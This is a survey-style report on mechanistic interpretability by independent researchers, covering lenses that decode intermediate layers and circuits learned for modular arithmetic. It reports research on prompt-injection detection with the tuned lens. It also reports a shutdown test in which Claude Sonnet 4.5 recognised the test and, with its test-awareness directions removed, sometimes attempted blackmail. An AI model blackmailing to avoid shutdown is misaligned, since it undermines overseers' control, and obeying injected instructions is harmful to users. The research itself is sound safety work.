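# Lasting contributions of volunteer and independent mechanistic interpretability researchers

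## Model internals, the early laboratory work and who counts as independent

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, people try to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. These are its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it produces while processing a particular input. Chris Olah introduced the name in 2020, while he was at OpenAI. Most work since then has dealt with transformers, the kind of network used in language models such as GPT and Claude.

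Much of the best-known work in mechanistic interpretability came from people outside the companies that build the most capable models. Some were unpaid and posted their results on blogs and forums; others wrote papers during research programmes of a few months. Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ran their own interpretability teams in the same years, and people moved back and forth, so attributing the work takes some care. Whether any of this research has improved safety is unsettled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it is not yet clear whether current methods suit the failures that behavioural testing misses.

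### Inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer of the network in turn takes this vector as input, computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, a concept central to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

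A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token assigns a weight to each earlier token (and to the current one), takes a compressed copy of the stream at each of those positions, mixes the copies according to the weights and adds the mixture to the stream at its own position. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the "neurons"), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. If x is the stream on entering the layer, then

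x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, has 8 layers with 8 heads each, a stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the stream is the sum of everything earlier components have put into it, so any weighted sum of its entries splits into separate contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original token. A researcher who finds a weighted sum that matters can therefore trace which components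 produced it.

### Directions, probes and interventions

Weighted sums of this sort are the field's basic measurement. A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as the stream, and the dot product of the two measures how far the stream points along it. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French. Many researchers suspect that models represent features as directions, although Nanda and colleagues still described this linear representation hypothesis as controversial in 2023.

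Suppose the stream had only three entries and the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) stood for "this text is French". At a token in a French sentence, the stream is (2, 1, 3), and the reading along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. At a token in an English sentence, the stream is (1, 4, −2), and the reading is 0.6 + 0 − 1.6 = −1.0. With a cut-off of 1, only the first token registers as French. The middle entry doesn't affect the reading, although it is large in the English case, because the middle entry of d is 0.

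The usual way to find d is to collect activations from texts with known labels and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights give the direction. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, can detect more, but it may compute the result itself instead of reading one the model has already computed. Probing has misled researchers before. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, recalls that many early methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

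Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can perform an ablation, removing a component or a direction and observing what changes. Subtracting 3.6 × d from the French token's stream leaves (−0.16, 1, 0.12), which has no component along d and is unchanged at right angles to it. If the model then stops answering in French, the direction probably contributed to that behavior. Steering vectors are based on the opposite operation, adding a multiple of d.

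Activation patching is a finer tool and needs two runs. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and stores its activations, then runs "The capital of France is" with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart, such as the stream at layer 5 on the country's name. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the information about which country was named. Repeating the swap for every layer and position maps where the relevant information is at each stage.

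Researchers use maps like these to identify a circuit, the subset of components and connections they think is responsible for a particular task. The standard example is the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model can predict B because some attention heads locate an earlier A and, in combination with others, attend to the token that came after it. Researchers disagree about how much a circuit has to explain. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some now want a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet that standard, because a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the right token leads it to predict B.

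The superposition hypothesis also explains why the work is hard. A stream of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably tracks far more properties than that. According to the hypothesis, models fit them in by letting directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a cut-off at zero still sorts them correctly. If all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and none of the features can be read. The scheme therefore works as long as few features occur together. It also means that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so studying neurons one by one is misleading.

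### The laboratory starting point

The laboratories' early work begins with the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. In the opening article, *Zoom in* (2020), Olah and a group at OpenAI that included Goh, Petrov and Carter proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Olah later confirmed that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification and were then under heavy criticism.

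Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Their framework paper of December 2021 contained the first explicit definition of the field, which compared it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. In a March 2022 paper on induction heads, the team explored the hypothesis that these heads are the main mechanism by which models learn from examples within a prompt, and reported an abrupt change during training that nobody had described before. In June they tried a different neuron design that raised the share of neurons with a recognisable meaning. Later that year they built toy models small enough to show fully how polysemanticity arises. Anthropic published all of this as web essays open to any reader, listed in its Transformer Circuits Thread.

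### The researchers who were already there

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), most of them at universities, had been studying the internals of language models for years by then. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies to 2016, when researchers usually worked on recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. NLP researchers trained probes for grammatical structure, tied individual neurons to sentiment or syntax, and identified which attention heads in Google's BERT followed grammatical relations, in some cases with causal tests. They had a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020.

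The newcomers mostly did not know this literature. Many came from outside NLP or machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared results mainly on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up AI progress. NLP researchers often did not know the group existed, and when its papers began to reach conferences, several complained publicly that it was reinventing old tools. For example, Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited activation patching to a model-editing paper of the same year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

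Both authors come from NLP and give one side's account of a dispute, though they did discuss it with Olah and Nanda. They conclude that "mechanistic" now often indicates which community an author belongs to and little about method. Two years later, Barez and colleagues describe the separate communities as having increasingly converged under the one name, and trace the field back to work on distributed representations in the 1980s. Claims that a volunteer or fellow did something first therefore need checking against the NLP papers of 2016 to 2020 as well as the laboratories' work.

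### Who counts as independent

A researcher counts as independent here if no frontier laboratory employed them to do the work at the time. The clearest case is an unaffiliated person, with an unrelated job or no job, who writes up experiments on a blog. Fellows, who join a funded and mentored research programme for some months, also qualify. Academics and the staff of non-profits such as EleutherAI meet the definition too, but an institution pays them to do research, often for years at a time and with its own computing budget. Their work is therefore credited to the institution here, and counts towards the independent record mainly where volunteers or fellows did it with them.

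Neel Nanda is the hardest person to classify under this rule. Elhage and colleagues list him as a core research contributor to the 2021 framework paper, with Anthropic as his affiliation, so his work on it clearly counts as laboratory work. By the autumn of 2022 he was mentoring newcomers. The 2023 Othello paper, whose central finding is that Othello-GPT encodes the state of the board along simple directions, gives his affiliation as "Independent" in one version and Google DeepMind in another. A byline can record where an author worked during the research or where he worked when the paper was published, so the two versions do not settle who was paying him at the time. His co-authors were at the University of Michigan and Harvard. The paper is best treated as a mixed case that leans independent, and this report should flag that whenever it mentions the paper.

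Fellowships raise a different difficulty, and most of the examples come from one programme, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative started it jointly, with money from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* page records about $1.0 million in grants for the second cohort alone. MATS announced that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, was offering the winter 2022 cohort stipends of up to $22,000 across the two phases. MATS became a separate non-profit in 2024 and took in about 90 scholars that year. Its *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London, and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Some then win a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Applicants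 need no background in AI safety. Interpretability is only one of the subjects, so the more than 215 publications that MATS reports over four years also include work on governance, security and many other topics.

No laboratory employs these fellows, but laboratory staff often choose what they work on. In 2022 mentors picked the initial direction, and MATS expected scholars to develop their own as the programme went on. One group of streams in summer 2026 starts with an Anthropic-run session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones. In an earlier case, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page, Nina Panickssery's 2023 fellowship under Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger led to a paper on steering Meta's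 Llama 2 model, and she now works at Anthropic.

Her paper counts as independent work under the employment rule, though a reader could reasonably object that this gives outsiders too much credit. Classifying papers by a mentor's influence would be worse, because employment is on record, while a finished paper rarely shows how much of the idea came up in weekly meetings. It is better to keep the rule and name the supervisor's laboratory alongside the fellow. Programmes that a laboratory runs itself, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, are closest to the boundary between independent and laboratory work.

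### What makes a contribution last

A result has held up if people other than its authors tested the central claim and confirmed it, perhaps within limits they could state. The test must be published, and it can be the same experiment on a different model, a comparison with a stronger baseline, or an attempt to break the claim. Rerunning the original code on the original model is weaker evidence, since it catches bugs but not misinterpretations. Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey, and these are mostly useful for this weaker kind of check.

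To show that others took up a result, one needs a document in which they use it: the methods section of a later paper, a software package that depends on the tool, or a laboratory's own account of a product or safety evaluation. A citation is not enough, because authors also cite work in passing or to reject it. Adoption doesn't prove that a result is true, either. For example, probing spread through NLP from 2016, before papers in 2018 and 2019 reported that random embeddings could beat trained ones.

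Showing that a method is still in use in 2026 requires a document from that year, and surveys are weak evidence. The survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on sparse autoencoders, transcoders, steering vectors and the logit lens, and independent researchers had some part in the history of each. A section in a survey means that specialists still think a method is worth teaching. Evidence of use would be a new experiment that relies on the method, or a laboratory that runs it on a current model.

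## The logit lens and its descendants, 2020 to 2026

In August 2020 a blogger who goes by nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post introduced the logit lens, a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped computing after a given layer. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training or labelled data. Nostalgebraist developed it on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and shared a notebook so that readers could try it. The author named no employer, so the post counts as independent work.

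### Reading a guess from every layer

Logits are the token scores that a model normally computes once, after the last layer. The logit lens computes them early:

1. Run the model on some text and store the residual stream at one token, after one layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the output matrix.
3. Multiply by the output matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary.
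4. Convert the scores to probabilities and read the top token as the model's guess at that depth.

In the largest GPT-2 this turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, and a researcher can repeat it at all 48 layers. Because the stream is a running total, using the lens amounts to assuming that the later layers add nothing. With W for the output matrix and x_k for the stream after layer k:

model's own scores = W · norm(x_k + updates from all later layers)

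logit lens scores = W · norm(x_k)

Suppose a model had a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its output matrix scores "million" by the first number, "billion" by the second and "apples" by minus their sum. Ignoring the normalisation, the readout for a sentence ending "a model with 175" might look like this:

| After layer | Stream | million | billion | apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
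| 2 | (0.1, 0.1) | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | (1, 0.5) | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 20 | (1, 3) | 12% | 88% | under 1% |

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, but the correct token was "billion". After "an aut", the prediction changed from "oreceptor" in an early layer to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, followed by words of roughly the right type and then better predictions. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually already among the top candidates.

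It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and applying the output matrix to the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless results. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

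Nostalgebraist also claimed in the post that the input token disappears from the readout almost at once. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that the plots behind this claim used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another whose value depends on which comes first. Nostalgebraist added plots that compared each layer with the input instead. In these, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so some trace of it remained. Nostalgebraist had already cautioned more broadly in the post that activations probably contain information that no list of next-token guesses can show.

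### The tuned lens

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on many other models. In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open model from EleutherAI. Some of them needed a variant that keeps the last layer in place. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found this variant only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

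Belrose and colleagues gave two explanations for why the logit lens fails on some models. The updates from later layers may be far from zero on average, so skipping them removes a constant that the output matrix relies on. Layers also store information differently, which the researchers call representational drift. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two dimensions with extremely high variance appeared at an early layer and dominated the activations from then on. Even without those two dimensions, the structure of the activations was less similar between distant layers than between neighbouring ones.

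They also measured the lens's bias. Over a large body of text, they averaged the probability that the lens gave each token in the vocabulary, and did the same for the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two sets of averages would match. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits.

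Their tuned lens adds a learned correction before the output matrix:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(A_k x_k + b_k)

For each layer k, a square matrix A_k and a constant vector b_k define an affine map. The authors start A_k as the identity, so training begins from the plain logit lens, and adjust both parts to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's own final distribution, whether or not the model's prediction is right. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model doesn't have. Training a full set of lenses for one model took under an hour on a single eight-GPU machine, and the authors released ready-made lenses for common models.

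The tuned lens had much lower bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It also carried over to related models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna directly.

A more practical test used prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in a model's input. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without a line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer, then gave the results to an outlier detector fitted only to normal prompts. In the table, 1.00 means the detector scored every injected prompt as more unusual than every normal one, and 0.50 is chance.

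| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without a lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens detected prompt injections clearly better than the logit lens on several tasks. But a baseline that measured how far a middle-layer activation lay from normal ones matched or beat the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge. The results are good evidence that the tuned lens improves on the logit lens, but they do little to show that detecting prompt injections requires a lens.

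Another experiment used the layer at which a model's answer stops changing as a sign of how hard a question is, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On QNLI, the correlation was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

The tuned lens authors worked at EleutherAI, the non-profit FAR AI and three universities, and they thanked nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the paper. The tuned lens is therefore institutional work that built directly on an independent blog post.

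### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published a third version in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it is about to write something else. They used the logit lens's idea of decoding intermediate layers into vocabulary and the tuned lens's idea of one linear map per layer, but obtained the map differently.

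Their map is a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. If raising the third number in the stream at layer 20 by 0.01 raises the fifth number in the final stream by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The authors compute the table for each of 1,000 text samples. They include the effects of a change at one token on the model's output at that token and all later ones, and average everything into one matrix per layer, J_k:

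Jacobian lens scores = W · norm(J_k x_k)

If J_k is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate the model's general disposition to output a word from how it uses that word in a particular sentence.

Each vocabulary token now has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network, useful from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and turned into next-token predictions in the last few layers.

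The main evidence comes from swapping one token's direction for another's while the model runs. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

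The researchers also built a representation of each hidden concept without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, or 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed. So the small J-space component had most of the causal effect.

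Removing the J-space barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but it reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero. The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collected responses from experts including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory's neuronal version.

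In a safety test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, Sonnet 4.5 made no attempt in 180 runs, and it often stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

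Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses. One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model can reach only by first identifying Mars:

| Lens | Map applied to the stream | Top readout on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | fragments such as "vah" until 58% of depth, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | trained to match the final output | "red" from 38% of depth onwards |
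| Jacobian lens | averaged Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On each of six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, the Jacobian lens found that step most often, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last, and on two sets it almost never found the step. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's actual next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. This is expected from how each lens is made, and all six tests measure what the Jacobian lens was designed to find.

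The tuned lens has a more serious weakness in the first third of the network, where its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_k, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions at those layers therefore reveal little about what the model has computed from a particular text. Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as very useful in practice and able to capture much of the same structure in the later layers, though less reliably.

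Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own models. It also released code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Outside checks are still limited. *JLence*, a personal project on GitHub, reimplements the method on a Mac for Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its validation suite mainly confirms that the code calculates the Jacobian correctly. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

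### How much a readout proves

Like a probe, a lens can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. This is Barez and colleagues' central objection to the logit lens and the tuned lens, which they call correlational.

Belrose and colleagues had partly anticipated the concern that the tuned lens might rely on features irrelevant to the model. They identified the directions that most affected the lens at one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, then removed the same directions from the model. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered much to the lens but little to the model. This makes it less likely that the lens relies on irrelevant features, but leaves open whether the model used a specific word in a specific sentence.

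The Jacobian lens starts from causal effects averaged over many texts, so a word in its readout may not affect the model's answer to a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

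The lens can also miss a computation, so an empty readout doesn't rule one out. The model could continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires keeping track of line length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the prompt asked about the count. The authors don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan. They also report that some readouts made no sense to them, and that the lens can only show concepts with a single-token name, so "blackmail", for instance, appears as "black".

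Barez and colleagues rate the Jacobian lens highest of the three. In their view, the logit lens is intuitive but assumes that every layer uses the output layer's format. The tuned lens corrects for differences in format but may hide intermediate steps behind the final answer. They consider the Jacobian lens the closest to showing what a model is computing, but note that it works on single tokens and only in some layers. Their evidence for its advantages, and for the tuned lens skipping steps, comes from the Anthropic paper, so their ranking isn't independent confirmation. One of the survey's co-authors is also affiliated with Anthropic, and Stella Biderman, a senior adviser on the survey, co-wrote the tuned lens paper.

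The survey also states that the two older lenses are largely useless for interventions, which seems too strong. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions changed answers less often than their own swaps did, but they also cite earlier work in which Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find a model's intermediate answer and then redirected its final answer.

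## Reverse-engineering networks that learn arithmetic, 2022 to 2024

A lens can show what information a model holds at some depth, but not how the model calculated it. To recover a whole calculation, some independent researchers studied very small networks that learn arithmetic, where they could check an explanation against every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds.

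Neel Nanda did most of the research. The paper lists him, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, while Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper counts as independent work, although Nanda wrote in it that the investigation would never have happened without mentorship from Anthropic's interpretability team, most notably Chris Olah.

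### Grokking

The network showed a behaviour called grokking, in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but stays near chance on unseen examples until much later in training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), from a group at OpenAI, was the first paper to report it. The group trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition modulo 97 (addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97). They hid part of each table and tested whether the network could fill in the gaps. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

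In the clearest example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely rose until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank and mostly disappeared with larger sets. Weight decay, a penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

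The role of weight decay is not entirely clear. Power and colleagues left it out of their clearest example, to show how long generalisation can be delayed. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and with a much weaker effect.

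### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through that data.

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours. A frequency k sets the spacing: counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. With w = 2πk/113, the number a sits at the angle w × a. The network then adds in three steps:

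1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle.
3. The output matrices compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c.

Steps 2 and 3 use standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

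sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

score for c = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Adding 113 always means a whole number of turns around the circle, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 fall at the same point.

For example, 100 + 30 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number increases its angle by about 44.6 degrees, so 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 30 is at 258.1 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.21 and −0.98 for 30. The first identity gives (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79, and the second gives (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

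A single frequency is not enough. At frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 sits only 3 degrees away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up the scores. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
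| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable weight in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

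They then tested these findings by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. In the MLP, removing the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the summed angles raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 or so that random guessing would give.

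The algorithm also gave them a way to follow training from the inside. They defined two measures:

- restricted loss, which keeps only the five key frequencies in the output and measures how well the network does with them
- excluded loss, which removes the key frequencies and measures how well the network still does on its training data

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was not relying on the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, test performance stayed poor, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched to the circular method for its training answers. Test loss dropped suddenly only after the network had built this algorithm, in a last phase lasting until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the leftover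 memorisation.

This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. The two measures are limited as forecasting tools, since the researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could define either one. They acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task.

### The clock and the pizza

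In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether other networks learn the same method, which they named the Clock. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer, the closest match to the network in the grokking paper, used the Clock. A version with its attention weights fixed at a constant value used another method, which they called the Pizza.

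The Clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention makes this possible because a weight computed from one token scales information from another. Without adjustable attention, the network averages the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

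The network then has to double the angle. It can do so approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons can easily produce absolute values. For one circle, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. In the earlier example, 100 + 30 gives the correct answer a score of 1 under the Clock and 0.52 under the Pizza. The sum 67 + 63 also equals 17 modulo 113, but those two numbers are almost opposite each other at frequency 14, so their midpoint is nearly at the centre of the circle and the Pizza score falls to 0.01. A Pizza network needs several circles to handle such pairs. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

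Two tests helped tell the methods apart. The first measured how much the correct answer's score depended on a − b, since strong dependence points to the Pizza. The second compared how the score responded to small changes in each input's vector. The Pizza treats the two inputs alike and the Clock generally doesn't, so similar responses are evidence against the Clock. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

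The circular embedding and the frequency ablations cannot distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because both algorithms start from the same circles and fail without them. Fitting a formula to the outputs can also mislead. After the researchers isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, but the Clock formula explained about 75%, so a researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

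They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks of two to four layers. These shares would be higher with a looser threshold than the strict one used, which was 99.5% on the paper's measure of circularity. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

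The corrected result is therefore that only some networks, including the one in the grokking paper and others with strong attention, learn modular addition by rotating around a circle. Similar networks may instead use the Pizza, several copies of it in parallel, possibly a mixture of Clock and Pizza, or a method that Zhong and colleagues did not identify. All of them can reach perfect accuracy, so their answers alone don't show which method they use.

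### The dispute over group multiplication

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the rotation method was one case of something more general. Bilal Chughtai led the project as a MATS fellow mentored by Nanda. The project began with a conversation at a party, and Sam Marks then contributed the core idea.

They trained networks on groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of reordering five objects, called permutations, form another group, S5, in which the order of combination matters.

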